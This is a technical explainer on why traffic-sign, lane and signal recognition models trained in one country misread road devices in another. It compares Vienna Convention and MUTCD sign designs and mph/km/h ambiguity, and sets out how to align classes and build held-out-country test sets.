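# Reading Foreign Road Signs, Lane Markings and Traffic Lights: How Driving Perception Models Fail Across Borders and How to Test Them

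## What a driving camera has to read, and what changes at a border

Driving perception is the part of an automated or driver-assistance system that turns sensor data into a description of the road. This includes reading traffic control devices, which are the official signs, road markings and traffic signals that direct road users. The software that does this today consists mostly of neural networks trained on labelled photographs from particular countries. Across a border, a network trained on German roads may encounter devices that look different from German ones, that fit none of the categories it learned, or that look the same as German ones but mean something else.

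A driving system uses signs to control speed and choose a route. It uses lane lines to stay in its lane and help find its position on a map, while stop lines, arrows and crossings show where it must stop and which turns its lane allows. It uses traffic signals to decide whether it may enter the junction now. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of current systems, finds that cameras are the main sensors for reading signs, markings and signals, because these are small and carry their meaning in colour and fine detail. Lidar (laser ranging) and radar mostly add geometry.

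Most of the world's road signs are based on two rulebooks. The Vienna Convention, a 1968 treaty, gives each class of sign characteristic shapes and colours and favours symbols over words (United Nations, *Convention on road signs and signals*, 1978). The United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* status page lists 75 parties, including most of Europe, though Britain signed and never ratified. The other rulebook is the US Federal Highway Administration's Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), whose signs rely more on written words. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, Canada and Australia base their signs substantially on the MUTCD, which has also influenced signs in South America and parts of Asia.

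### One speed-limit sign, from pixels to planner

A distant roadside sign, round with a red ring and the number 50, occupies very few of the perhaps two million pixels in a camera image. Its width in pixels is roughly f × W / Z, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, W is the sign's width and Z is its distance. With f = 1,500, a sign 0.6 metres wide spans 9 pixels at 100 metres and 30 pixels at 30 metres. A car doing 50 km/h covers those last 30 metres in about two seconds.

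A detector finds where an object is in the image by returning a box around each candidate sign, with a score for how likely the box is to contain one. Testers compare each box with one that a person drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together, and count a hit if the ratio passes a threshold, often one half.

The software then cuts the box out of the image and resizes this crop to the next network's input size. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, built TS-1M, a collection of more than a million sign images from around the world, and resized its crops to 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging a distant sign adds no detail, and TS-1M has a separate, harder test for crops that start below 30 by 30 pixels.

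Now comes the classifier, which decides which kind of sign the crop shows. It has a fixed list of K labels and computes a raw score z for each. A standard final step, called softmax, turns the raw scores into numbers that behave like probabilities:

score of label k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The system picks the label with the highest score, and engineers usually call that score the model's confidence. Because the scores always add up to one, the system always picks some label, even if the sign in the crop isn't on the list. The list has 43 labels in GTSRB, a widely used German dataset, and 454 in TS-1M. Some newer systems use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which compares the crop with written descriptions of the signs and picks the closest. This makes the list easier to edit, but the system can still only choose from what is on it.

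Some designs merge the detector and classifier into one network, which still has to do both jobs. Either way, the output is a class label, such as "speed limit 50". The planner, the component that chooses the car's path and speed, also needs to know which stretch of road the sign governs, which lanes it applies to and which unit the 50 is in. It may also have a speed limit from a map. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which covers the speed-assistance systems in cars, lets a system use cameras, maps and machine learning, but states that an actual numerical sign on the road should take precedence over any other information in the vehicle. Because the car detects the sign only through its camera, a confident misreading will override a correct map if a manufacturer applies this principle literally.

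Detection and classification errors add up. If the detector finds 95 of 100 signs and the classifier gets 95% of those right, the planner receives about 90 correct labels. Many published sign tests, including TS-1M's, use signs already cropped with the source datasets' annotated boxes. These tests measure only the classifier, so a detector that misses unfamiliar foreign signs doesn't lower the score.

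### Lane lines and traffic lights

A lane line is long, thin and often half hidden by other cars or worn away, so the network has to recover a continuous curve rather than draw a box around an object. Early systems marked lane pixels in the camera image or fitted curves to them. Newer ones, according to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, place the lines in three dimensions or in a view from above, and many output chains of points that a planner can use directly. Testers therefore measure distances between predicted and true lines instead of overlap between boxes. A predicted line can score well on this measure because it runs close to the true one, yet still lead into the wrong branch at an intersection. The measure also ignores what the line means, and a detector that returns only geometry needs another component to identify whether a line is solid or broken, white or yellow. Stop lines,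 arrows and words on the road surface are usually handled by a separate recogniser that works more like the one for signs.

To read a traffic light, the system first detects the signal head, much as it detects a sign. It then has to recognise the light's state, which can change from second to second and may be red, yellow, green, off, an arrow or a flashing lamp. One frame of a flashing green light shows the lamp either lit or dark, so the system has to combine several frames. It must also work out which of the visible signals applies to its own lane, which depends partly on where a country puts its signals. The survey reports that most traffic-light datasets lack labels for this last step. A model can therefore score well on them even if it picks the wrong signal for its lane.

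### Accuracy and recall

Two measures recur in every comparison between countries. Accuracy is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly:

accuracy = correct labels / all test images

Recall looks at one class at a time. It is the share of that class's images that the model recognises:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Here an image of the class counts as a true positive if the model labels it correctly, and as a false negative if the model gives it another label or none.

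Accuracy and recall can differ widely. Suppose a test set holds 980 speed-limit signs and 20 no-entry signs, and a classifier labels them all "speed limit". Its accuracy is 98%, but its recall on no-entry signs is zero. Macro-recall, the average of the recall of all classes with equal weight, is 50%. Real gaps are smaller. Zhao and colleagues measured 92.6% accuracy and 86.3% macro-recall for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on TS-1M's ordinary test set. For a border crossing, the recall of individual classes matters more than the average suggests, because the signs that differ abroad may be few and may include those that forbid entry or require a stop.

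### Four ways a border can break the match

A perception shift is a difference between the training images and the images met in use that can change what a model recognises. Some notation helps to keep the varieties apart. Let x be the image and y its meaning, that is, what the device requires of the driver or tells him. Write p for probabilities in the source country, whose data trained the model, and q for the same probabilities in the target country, where the car is to drive. One can split the joint probability of image and meaning in two ways:

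p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(y) is how common each meaning is, p(x|y) is what devices with that meaning look like, and p(y|x) is what a given image means. The classifier estimates p(y|x).

**Changed appearance** means that the same meaning looks different, so q(x|y) differs from p(x|y). A stop sign is a red octagon in most countries and a red triangle pointing down in Japan. Machine-learning papers mostly treat such cases as covariate shift, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines as a change in the inputs while the meaning of any given input stays the same. One model can learn both signs, because reading the triangle as "stop" doesn't conflict with reading the octagon the same way.

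**Changed mix (q(y) ≠ p(y)).** The signs look the same as at home, but some are more common and others rarer. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes this case formally. Suppose that signs for 60 are four times as common as signs for 80 in the source country, and that the two are equally common in the target country. A blurred crop fits "80" twice as well as "60". At home, the odds of 60 against 80 are 4 × ½ = 2, so the right guess is 60. Abroad, they are 1 × ½ = ½, so the right guess is 80. If the new frequencies are known, the model can be corrected without retraining by multiplying each class's score by q(y)/p(y) and rescaling the results to add up to one.

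**A label is missing when q(y) is above zero for a meaning the model has no label for.** The United Nations' *Lithuania* (2026), a notice from June, records that the country may keep a plate with a green arrow fixed beside the red light. The plate lets drivers turn right on red after they stop and make sure the way is clear. A model from a country without such plates has no label for this one. Its nearest label may be a lit green arrow, which does not require drivers to stop first.

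**Changed meaning.** The same appearance means something different across the border, so q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). This is usually called concept shift. A red ring with a 50 in it limits drivers to 50 km/h in France but to 50 mph, about 80 km/h, in Britain. A system built for Britain that still assumed miles per hour in France would read the number correctly but allow about 80 km/h where the limit is 50.

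*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tabulates the standard types of shift and lists p(y|x) as changing under both changed mix and changed meaning, so a change in p(y|x) alone doesn't distinguish them. In the blurred-crop example, the best reading flipped from 60 to 80 only because the image was ambiguous; a sharp picture of a 60 means 60 in both countries. Under changed meaning, the correct reading differs between countries even when the picture is perfectly clear.

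### Why a confident model fails worst when meanings change

Engineers commonly guard against misreadings with a confidence threshold. The system acts on a label only if its score exceeds, say, 0.9, and otherwise relies on the map or drives cautiously. This offers some protection against an unfamiliar appearance or a missing label, because strange image crops often produce low scores. Neural networks can still be confidently wrong about images unlike any in their training data, but even then the image contains something unusual that a check could detect.

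A confidence score can't reveal that a sign's meaning has changed if the sign looks the same. The French 50 looks like the British 50, so the model gives it the same high score. That score is a good estimate of p(y|x), the meaning in the source country, but the planner needs q(y|x), the meaning in the new country. No threshold on the score separates the two signs, and neither a sharper camera nor a larger network of the same kind would help. A second common safeguard, a detector for images unlike the training data, fails for the same reason. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* defines the pure case of changed meaning as one where the distribution of inputs stays the same, so in that case even a thousand hours of unlabelled video from the new country would show no difference.

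A footnote in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which a task's two labels swap meanings while the inputs stay the same. A model that was right 99% of the time is then right 1% of the time, so a model that learned the first country's labels more accurately does worse in the second. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift the hardest type of dataset shift for any model that learns from examples, since the change is "external to the learning procedure" and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes.

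Ordinary tests can miss it too. If the test's label is "speed limit 50", the British system in France gets a perfect score, because the label is correct and the error occurs only when the planner turns 50 into a speed. Measuring how far meanings have changed is also difficult, because p(y|x) and q(y|x) refer to the same image and no two photographs match pixel for pixel. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this by pairing inputs from the two settings so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then comparing the meanings within each pair. For road signs, somebody would still have to label images from the target country with what they mean there.

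Each country has written down its road rules, however, and a car can usually tell which country it is in. If the model takes the country c as an input, the unstable p(y|x) becomes p(y|x, c), which stays the same until a government changes its signs. A satellite position and a map can supply c reliably, which the image cannot. This approach also requires a list of the devices whose meaning depends on the country.

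## Comparing two countries' traffic signs

Before running any model, an engineer can list most of the differences between two countries' signs by comparing their official sign catalogues. Each catalogue, usually an annex to the country's traffic law, gives a drawing and a legal meaning for every sign. The Vienna Convention and the MUTCD explain much of what the catalogues contain, but they aren't a substitute, because countries depart from both.

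The comparison has to run in both directions. A forward search takes each label that the model knows and looks for the target country's sign with the same meaning. It turns up signs that look different abroad. A backward search takes each sign in the target country's catalogue and looks for the label that it most resembles, which turns up look-alikes and signs that have no label at all. Somebody who does only the forward search will miss both. Each sign then goes into one of four groups:

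- Same look: the two countries use nearly the same drawing for the same meaning.
- Redrawn: both countries have a sign for this meaning, but the drawings differ. This is the changed appearance described earlier.
- No counterpart: only one of the two countries has a sign for this meaning. If that is the target country, the model lacks a label. If it is the source country, the model has a spare label, which can still attract images that belong elsewhere.
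- Similar look, another meaning: a sign in the target country resembles a label that would be wrong for it.

A catalogue doesn't show how common each sign is on the road, so comparing sign frequencies between the two countries requires counts from street images. Deciding which signs look alike is also a matter of judgement at this stage, and networks don't always confuse the signs that people would, so the finished list is a set of predictions to test.

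### The Vienna system

The United Nations text of the Convention that applied until November 2026 divides signs into danger warnings, regulatory signs and informative signs. Regulatory signs include priority signs, prohibitions, mandatory signs (such as "turn right") and special regulations (such as "motorway"). A sign's shape and colour show its class. In most member countries, a warning is a triangle with a red border, a prohibition is a disc with a red ring, and a mandatory sign is a blue disc with a white symbol. Informative signs are mostly rectangles. The main priority signs have their own shapes: an octagon for stop, a triangle pointing down for give way and a yellow diamond for a priority road.

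This helps a camera as much as it helps a driver. A crop ten pixels wide may show a red ring but no legible symbol inside it, and the ring alone rules out most of the labels. But a network that has learned this code will also apply it to signs that don't follow it.

The treaty allows two models of warning sign. *Proposal for amendments to Annex 1 and 3* (2021), a draft from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), gives their measurements. Model Aa is an equilateral triangle with a red border and a white or yellow background, normally about 0.9 metres along each side. Model Ab is a yellow square standing on one corner, with a thin black or dark blue rim and sides of about 0.6 metres. The two differ in outline and colour but have almost equal areas, 0.35 and 0.36 square metres, so a camera gets about as many pixels from one as from the other.

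Under Article 5, a country must pick one of the permitted signs or symbols and use it throughout its territory. The United Nations status page lists the choices of about fifty countries, and Chile is the only one listed with the diamond. For the stop sign, nearly all chose the red octagon. Bahrain, Cuba, Pakistan, San Marino and Senegal are listed with the alternative, a red-ringed disc containing a red triangle and the word STOP. These entries record legal choices, some by countries that joined in the 1970s, so anyone planning a test in a listed country should check recent street images before relying on its entry.

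### Why members of one treaty have different signs

Article 8 lets countries modify the treaty's symbols as long as they keep the "essential characteristics", a term the article doesn't define. Under Article 3, countries can also invent signs for meanings the treaty doesn't cover, and they don't have to adopt every sign it contains.

For UNECE's *Final report* (2021), a group of experts went through the treaty's signs one by one, using catalogues from 36 member countries. Most countries had their own version of the skidding car on the slippery-road sign, and one showed the car upright. The group accepted all of these versions. Six countries, including Sweden and Austria, had added a line for the road surface under the two cars on the no-overtaking sign. The sign banning motorcycles showed a rider in some countries but not in others.

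The group objected to some versions. Croatia, Iran, Luxembourg and three other countries showed a modern train on their level-crossing warning signs. The experts thought drivers could mistake it for a bus or a tram, and preferred the old steam engine. The red bar on Finland's no-left-turn sign ran the wrong way, and the Netherlands' no-U-turn sign had no bar. Kuwait used both permitted versions of the no-overtaking sign, despite the rule in Article 5. For the pedestrian-crossing sign, however, the group proposed changing the treaty, because most countries used a person on a striped crossing, a combination the treaty didn't contain.

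The experts were judging legal conformity, which is a poor guide to which signs will be hard for a network to recognise. Sweden and Finland fill their warning triangles and prohibition discs with yellow instead of white. This is legal but changes a large part of each sign, whereas a reversed bar breaks the rules but changes only a few pixels. UNECE pointed out that the single-choice rule didn't cover background colours, and Poland uses yellow for warning signs and white for prohibitions.

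Two more permitted differences are easy to overlook in a catalogue. Article 8 allows electronic signs to show light symbols on a dark background where the printed sign has dark symbols on a light one, but red must stay red. A printed 80 limit is black on white, for example, but may be white on black on a motorway gantry. Where traffic keeps left, some symbols must be mirrored, including the arrows on the roundabout warning sign and the cars on the no-overtaking sign.

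### The 2026 rewrite, and why old signs stay up

In May 2025, the UN circulated a complete rewrite of the Convention proposed by Lithuania and Luxembourg. Under the procedure in the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendments to the Convention* (2025), an amendment passes unless at least a third of the parties reject it or ask for a conference within twelve months. Two of the 75 parties rejected the rewrite, fewer than the 25 needed to block it. The official notice, the United Nations' *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (2026), set 12 November 2026 as the date it takes effect for every party except Chile and the Netherlands.

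According to the United Nations' *Netherlands (Kingdom of the): Notification of Non-Acceptance* (2025), the Dutch government objected because its domestic approval would take longer than a year, and said it would accept the changes afterwards. Chile disagreed with the substance. In the United Nations' *Chile* (2025), its government doubted that an amendment could replace a whole treaty, complained that nobody had invited it to the technical talks, and argued that some new drawings were worse than the old ones. For example, the amendment makes the two arrows on a priority sign the same width, but Chile wants to keep one thicker so that drivers can see more easily who has to give way.

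The experts had recommended dropping the circular stop sign and a version of mandatory signs that has a black symbol on white inside a red ring. *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a discussion on the forum of the mapping project OpenStreetMap, lists both among the changes adopted. The change to mandatory signs matters more for cameras, because a red ring around an arrow would suggest a prohibition in Germany but means that drivers must go that way in much of Latin America. Chile is outside the rewrite and most other Latin American countries were never bound by the treaty, so the red-ringed version will stay common there.

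The treaty's rewrite has also changed the code numbers that datasets and maps sometimes use to label signs. In the 2021 draft from UNECE, the roundabout warning moves from A, 22 to A-20.0, while A-22.0 becomes the warning of traffic congestion. Software that strips the punctuation and matches on "A22" would merge two different signs. The new text also won't apply identically in every country that accepted it. The United Nations' *Finland* (2026) records a reservation about the colour of the text on additional panels, the small plates below a sign.

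Article 3 gives a country that joins the Convention four years to deal with signs that look like treaty signs but mean something else, and fifteen years to replace its other non-conforming signs. Andorra, which acceded in September 2024, can keep some of its old signs until about 2040. This order also makes sense for cameras, since countries must deal with the look-alike signs first.

Those periods run from the day the Convention takes effect in a country, so they don't reliably predict how long a long-standing member will take to change its signs after an amendment. That usually depends on the country's own law. When Finland redesigned its signs in 2020, it allowed ten years for most of the changes, and The Nomad Today reported that workers would replace most signs only as they wore out. A few had to change at once because drivers might misunderstand them, including some that ban pedestrians,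 mopeds and cyclists. A catalogue of Finnish signs therefore needs both the old and new designs until about 2030. If it lists only the new ones, it will put some signs under "same look" when half of those on the road still have the old design.

### The American system

The 11th edition of the MUTCD, from December 2023, also ties meaning to shape and colour, but with a different code. Warning signs are yellow diamonds with black symbols or words. They are orange around roadworks and may be fluorescent yellow-green for schools, pedestrians and cyclists. Most regulatory signs are white rectangles with black text, and direction signs on major roads are green. Only the stop sign is an octagon, and only the yield (give-way) sign is a downward-pointing triangle.

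Countries that follow the Vienna Convention normally use circular signs for orders, whereas the American MUTCD assigns the circular shape to the advance warning of a railway crossing, a yellow disc with a black X and two Rs. American signs also use a red circle with a slash, for example to forbid a turn, but print it on a square white panel.

American signs rely on words, which shortens the distance at which a car can read them. SPEED LIMIT 55 and MINIMUM SPEED 40 are both white rectangles with a large number, and only the small words distinguish them. On the common 24-by-30-inch speed-limit sign, the letters are about 10 centimetres high and the numerals about 25. At 30 metres, the camera in the earlier example captures the letters at 5 pixels high and the numerals at 12 or 13. The car can therefore read the number from about two and a half times as far away as the words.

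The MUTCD sets a national standard, but a state's sign catalogue may differ from it. Some states adopt the manual as it is, some add a supplement and others issue their own version. As in Finland, many older signs stay up until they wear out.

### Countries that mix the two

Many countries don't follow either system for all their signs, so it is safer to check which design a country uses for each kind of sign than to classify the country by system.

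| Country | Warning sign | Speed-limit sign | Unit | Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | White triangle, red border | Number in a red ring | km/h | Party |
| Sweden | Yellow triangle, red border | Number in a red ring, yellow ground | km/h | Party |
| Chile | Yellow diamond | Number in a red ring | km/h | Party, outside the 2026 rewrite |
| United Kingdom | White triangle, red border | Number in a red ring | mph | Signed, never ratified |
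| South Africa | White triangle, red border | Number in a red ring | km/h | Not a party |
| Ireland | Yellow diamond | Number and "km/h" in a red ring | km/h | Not a party |
| Japan | Yellow diamond | Blue number in a red ring | km/h | Not a party |
| Australia | Yellow diamond | Red ring on a white rectangle | km/h | Not a party |
| Canada | Yellow diamond | White rectangle, "MAXIMUM" | km/h | Not a party |
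| United States | Yellow diamond | White rectangle, "SPEED LIMIT" | mph | Not a party |

In theory, a model trained on German signs should cope with Ireland's speed limits but struggle with its warnings. Membership of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals predicts little about how a country's signs look. Chile is a party but has American-looking warnings, while South Africa is not a party but has European-looking signs. South American countries mostly combine diamond warnings with red-ringed prohibitions, and their stop sign is usually an octagon with the word PARE. That word might confuse a model that has learned to read the letters, but may not affect one that recognises the octagon by its outline.

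Japan's minimum-speed and maximum-speed signs both show a blue number in a red ring, but the minimum-speed sign has a line under the number. A classifier trained on signs from a country that doesn't use this line could easily mistake a minimum of 50 for a maximum of 50.

Ten countries in southern Africa share a sign manual that they developed through the Southern African Development Community. Its permanent signs closely resemble Vienna signs. Signs at roadworks use the same shapes with a yellow background to show that they are temporary. In Sweden, yellow is the normal background colour. A model that learned in Sweden to ignore the difference between yellow and white would not be able to use colour to recognise temporary signs in South Africa.

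### Germany to the United States, sign by sign

The following list is for a model trained in Germany and used in the US. Most rows begin with a German sign, as in the forward search, but the last two begin with an American one.

| Sign | Germany | United States | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Red octagon, STOP | Red octagon, STOP | Same look |
| Give way | White triangle on its point, red border | Same shape, with the word YIELD | Redrawn slightly |
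| No entry | Red disc, white bar | Same disc on a white square, with the words DO NOT ENTER | Redrawn slightly |
| Dangerous bend | White triangle, red border, bent arrow | Yellow diamond, bent arrow | Redrawn |
| No overtaking | Red ring, one red and one black car | White rectangle, DO NOT PASS | Redrawn |
| Speed limit 50 | Red ring, 50, in km/h | White rectangle, SPEED LIMIT 50, in mph | Redrawn, and the unit changes |
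| End of all restrictions | White disc, diagonal black lines | None | No counterpart: spare label |
| Priority road | Yellow diamond, white border | Yellow diamonds are warnings | Similar look, another meaning |
| Junction where traffic from the right goes first | Black X in a red-bordered triangle | A black X on a yellow disc warns of a railway | Similar symbol, another meaning |
| No left turn | None: a blue disc with an arrow gives the permitted direction | Black arrow in a red circle with a slash | No counterpart: missing label |
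| State route 50 | Black number on a yellow rectangle for federal roads | In some states, a black number in a white circle on a black square | Resembles a speed limit |

Only the stop sign is unchanged. The rows illustrate the four groups and aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the whole catalogue changes.

The yellow diamond is probably the first thing to test. In the German dataset GTSRB, "priority road" is the only diamond, so an American warning sign has the same outline and colour as the sign that gives the driver priority. The worst case is the American "stop ahead" sign, a yellow diamond with a small red octagon on it. Most American warnings have a bold black symbol, which should help a network tell them from the plain German sign. But one kind of American object marker, used to mark an obstacle in or beside the road, is a plain yellow diamond of reflective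 sheeting.

The German and American no-overtaking signs share no shape, colour or symbol, so a sign classed as "redrawn" is effectively a new sign to a model, under an old label. The American sign is a white rectangle with black text, a format Germany uses for the supplementary plates below other signs. If the German training data treated those plates as background, the detector may have learned to ignore the kind of sign that carries most American rules. The US also marks no-passing zones with a yellow pennant, a triangle lying on its side, on the left of the road, where a system that searches mainly on the right could miss it.

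The speed-limit row has to be read together with the route marker. The forward search shows that the American speed-limit sign is a rectangle, but not that the US also uses a white disc with a black 50 as a route marker. The marker lacks the red ring of the other country's speed-limit sign, but at a distance or in poor light a network might still confuse the two.

A label for a sign that the other country doesn't use is mostly harmless, unless the software relies on seeing that sign. In Germany, the disc with diagonal lines is one way for a system to detect that a speed limit has ended. The US has no such sign, and a limit there normally holds until another sign replaces it. Software that needs a cancelling sign to end a limit would never end it in the US.

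Signs that look alike in the two countries but mean different things should be tested first, because the model is likely to misclassify them with high confidence. The remedy depends on how similar the signs are. A yellow American warning diamond with a black arrow looks different from a German priority sign, so a network can learn to tell them apart if it is trained on labelled American examples. More examples won't help when the two countries' signs are identical.

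### The same number in miles and kilometres

German and British speed-limit signs are the clearest example of a nearly identical pair. They differ only slightly in lettering, so comparing pictures alone would put them in the first group, "same look", even though the German limits are in kilometres per hour and the British ones are in miles per hour.

A system that assumes the wrong unit can make a car drive too fast or too slowly, depending on which country it was built for. A British system on the Continent allows too much speed, as in the French example earlier. A German system in Britain allows too little. Where the limit is 60 mph, it would hold the car to 60 km/h (37 mph), making it an obstacle to other drivers, who may legally do 97 km/h.

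The number itself helps a little. British signs use multiples of ten up to 70, so a 100 or a 120 can't be British. A 20 is common in Britain and fairly rare in Germany. But 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 occur in both countries, including the ordinary urban limits of 30 in Britain and 50 in Germany.

Other British signs cause similar problems. On distance signs, "m" stands for miles in Britain but metres in most of Europe, so "1 m" beside the service-area symbol on a British sign means about 1,600 metres. In Britain, a white disc with a black diagonal bar means that the national speed limit applies, which for cars is 60 mph on ordinary roads and 70 mph on dual carriageways. The German disc with diagonal lines ends the posted restrictions, which can leave a motorway with no speed limit. The treaty treats a solid band and parallel lines as versions of one sign, so a label set that follows the treaty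 would merge the British and German signs.

American speed-limit signs look so different from German ones that an engineer is bound to notice, and may consider the unit when adding the new class. The rectangular shape doesn't identify the unit either, since Canadian limits are also black numbers on white rectangles but are in kilometres per hour, not miles per hour.

Ireland changed from miles to kilometres in 2005 and printed "km/h" on its new speed-limit signs. Signs across the open border in Northern Ireland show only the number. A camera could read the unit, but the letters are small. If they take up a tenth of the height of a 0.6-metre sign, they are 3 pixels high at 30 metres in the earlier example and reach 10 pixels only at 9 metres, less than half a second before a car doing 80 km/h passes the sign. The software can determine the unit much sooner from the car's position on a map,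 provided that the map places the border correctly and the software switches units there.

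## Building a sign test set that spans countries

Comparing two countries' sign catalogues produces a list of signs that a model trained in one country will probably misread in the other. Checking that list requires labelled photographs from the target country and a way to match their labels to the ones the model knows. The strictest check is a held-out country test, in which the model trains on no images from the test country. Images are easy to find, since public datasets contain about a million photographs of signs. Mistakes in matching labels or in separating training images from test images are hard to spot, and many of them make a model look better than it is.

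### The national datasets

Most public collections cover a single country. The table lists a selection. The counts come from Zhao and colleagues, except for the Tunisian set, which Zwidi describes in *TUROS-TS* (2025). They are mostly counts of cropped signs, so a street photograph showing three signs counts three times.

| Country | Dataset | Classes | Sign images | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | STS | 20 | 5,582 | 2011 |
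| Germany | GTSRB | 43 | 51,839 | 2011 |
| United States | LISA | 47 | 7,855 | 2012 |
| Belgium | BelgiumTS | 62 | 7,125 | 2014 |
| China | TT100K | 127 | 30,000 | 2016 |
| Russia | RTSD | 106 | 105,509 | 2016 |
| Slovenia | DFG | 200 | 13,239 | 2019 |
| United States | ARTS | 175 | 36,187 | 2019 |
| Canada | CanadaTS | 39 | 204 | 2019 |
| Poland | PolishTS | 92 | 21,044 | 2020 |
| Turkey | TurkeyTS | 91 | 21,249 | 2020 |
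| India | IndiaTS | 85 | 5,726 | 2022 |
| Iran | PTSD | 43 | 16,421 | 2025 |
| Tunisia | TUROS-TS | 28 | 8,775 | 2025 |

The older sets are obsolete as benchmarks. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024) note in *Synset Signset Germany* that an early neural network made half as many errors on GTSRB as people did. But the older sets still supply most of the test images. Nine of the ten datasets that Zhao and colleagues use to test transfer between countries are national sets from this table.

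The totals overstate how many different signs the sets contain. RTSD's images are video frames that show only 15,630 physical signs. GTSRB's 39,209 training images come in runs of 30 shots of the same sign, so they show about 1,300 signs, or roughly 30 per class.

The sets also leave out much of each country's catalogue. GTSRB has 43 classes, while Sielemann and colleagues generated artificial images of 211 German signs, including some that Germany introduced in 2020. The Slovenian images come from a vehicle that drove through six municipalities, and according to ViCoS Lab's *DFG Traffic Sign Data Set* page, the set includes only signs with enough examples. Leaving out rare signs makes sense for training a classifier, but it is a drawback for a border test because a foreign model may well have no label for a rare national sign.

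### Three sets that cover many countries

The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD) started from new photographs on Mapillary, a platform where volunteers upload street-level images. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues sampled the platform country by country, taking 20% of the images each from North America, Europe and Asia, 15% each from South America and Oceania, and 10% from Africa. They covered both town and countryside, and kept the selected places far apart so that the same sign would rarely appear twice. The published set has 105,830 images, of which annotators fully labelled 52,453. For the other 53,377, software copied labels from nearby, fully labelled photographs of the same sign, using only photographs in the training set.

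Many countries have no complete public catalogue of their signs, so the annotators matched each photographed sign to one of thousands of template drawings from Wikimedia Commons, which a small network had sorted by how closely they resembled the sign. The team then grouped the chosen templates into classes, 400 in the published version. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, explain that templates with the same meaning share a class only if they also look similar. The German and American no-overtaking signs therefore have different labels.

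Only about 88,000 of the 257,541 sign boxes in MTSD carry one of its 400 class labels. The 2019 version, which had 313 classes, breaks down the rest: 85,122 signs were too small, blurred or hidden to classify, 23,407 were direction signs, 3,416 were highway shields, and about 45,000 others either had no template or had one outside the class list. The classification score excludes all of these, so it can't show whether a model trained on German signs mistakes an American route marker for a speed limit.

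Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *TSCLIP*, built CRTS (cross-regional traffic signs) from nine national datasets and MTSD, keeping 46 common classes and about 191,000 images. They grouped signs by meaning, so "no overtaking" is one class even though China and the US use different designs. No dataset has all 46 classes. The Russian set has 44, the German 31, the American 27 and the Iranian 26. To cover every class, the researchers trained on two datasets together, either China and Slovenia or Russia and the US, and tested on the other eight.

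TS-1M, from 2026, keeps far more classes. It merges published datasets with images from the internet and has 454 classes, almost all of them restrictions, prohibitions, warnings or guidance. Its 1,267,558 samples consist of about 975,000 original images and 293,000 copies that Zhao and colleagues rotated, recoloured, blurred or otherwise altered. Engineers usually apply this process, called augmentation, only to training images, but TS-1M includes altered copies in its test set too. If copies make up 23% of the test set, as they do of the whole dataset, the 233,611 test samples come from about 180,000 originals.

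For each test abroad, TS-1M trains a separate model without the target's dataset or images of the same region from other sources. Its tables treat each country as a region, so a model tested on Germany has presumably still been trained on Belgian and Slovenian signs, which follow the same treaty. The test therefore suits a manufacturer that already has data from across Europe, but it is too easy for one that has only American data.

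### Class alignment, step by step

Class alignment means deciding which sign categories in two datasets count as the same category. For a model trained on GTSRB and tested on ARTS, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Put a picture and a legal meaning beside every label. Half of the 22 datasets that Zhao and colleagues compare have no descriptive class names, including GTSRB, TT100K, RTSD, DFG and ARTS. Somebody has to look at the images to find out what class 22 is.
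2. Record the meaning and the design in separate columns. The two no-overtaking signs share a meaning but have different designs. MTSD stores the template that the annotator picked for each sign, so a tester with access to those records could regroup its signs later.
3. Merge labels that have the same meaning. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), which combines LISA with GTSRB, merges the two STOP classes, and also the American DO NOT ENTER with its German counterpart. A skidding car that one country draws slightly differently is no reason for a new label.
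4. Keep labels apart if drivers have to do different things. Zhao and colleagues separate speed limits of 30 and 40, no left turn and no right turn, restrictions on different vehicles, and no parking and no stopping. Units belong on this list too.
5. Decide what to do where one dataset has finer labels than the other. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020), which draws on sign labels for 72 countries, gives the example of a 60 limit for trucks. TT100K has one category for truck limits, while in GTSRB the same sign maps to both a truck category and a speed-limit category. A car that reads this sign as an ordinary 60 has the number right and still slows down for no reason. The tester should settle whether that counts as correct before seeing any results.
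6. Keep the signs that have no matching label, and mark them as unknown to the model. For each one, record which label the model chose and with what score. A system that can answer "unknown sign" deserves credit for doing so here, unlike one that answers "speed limit 50" with a score of 0.98.
7. Ask someone who knows the target country's traffic law to check the result. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all 454 categories by hand. Such a review can find a bad merge, but it won't find single photographs with the wrong label.

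A test measures different things depending on whether it groups signs by meaning or by design. If it groups them by meaning, the American DO NOT PASS sign is a different design within the German model's "no overtaking" class, and misclassifying it lowers recall for that class. If it groups them by design, the sign belongs to a class the model doesn't have, and a tester who keeps only shared classes will drop it. With both columns in the table, a tester can compute results either way and state which grouping a figure uses.

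### What a test on shared classes leaves out

Keeping only shared classes ensures that every test image has a correct answer on the model's list, but it discards many images. CRTS retains 15,393 images from ARTS, about 43% of the total in the table, and 4,769 from DFG, about 36%. This restriction removes any sign unique to the target country, along with every look-alike whose true meaning isn't among the shared classes. Zhao and colleagues point out that the 46 classes of CRTS leave many region-specific signs untested.

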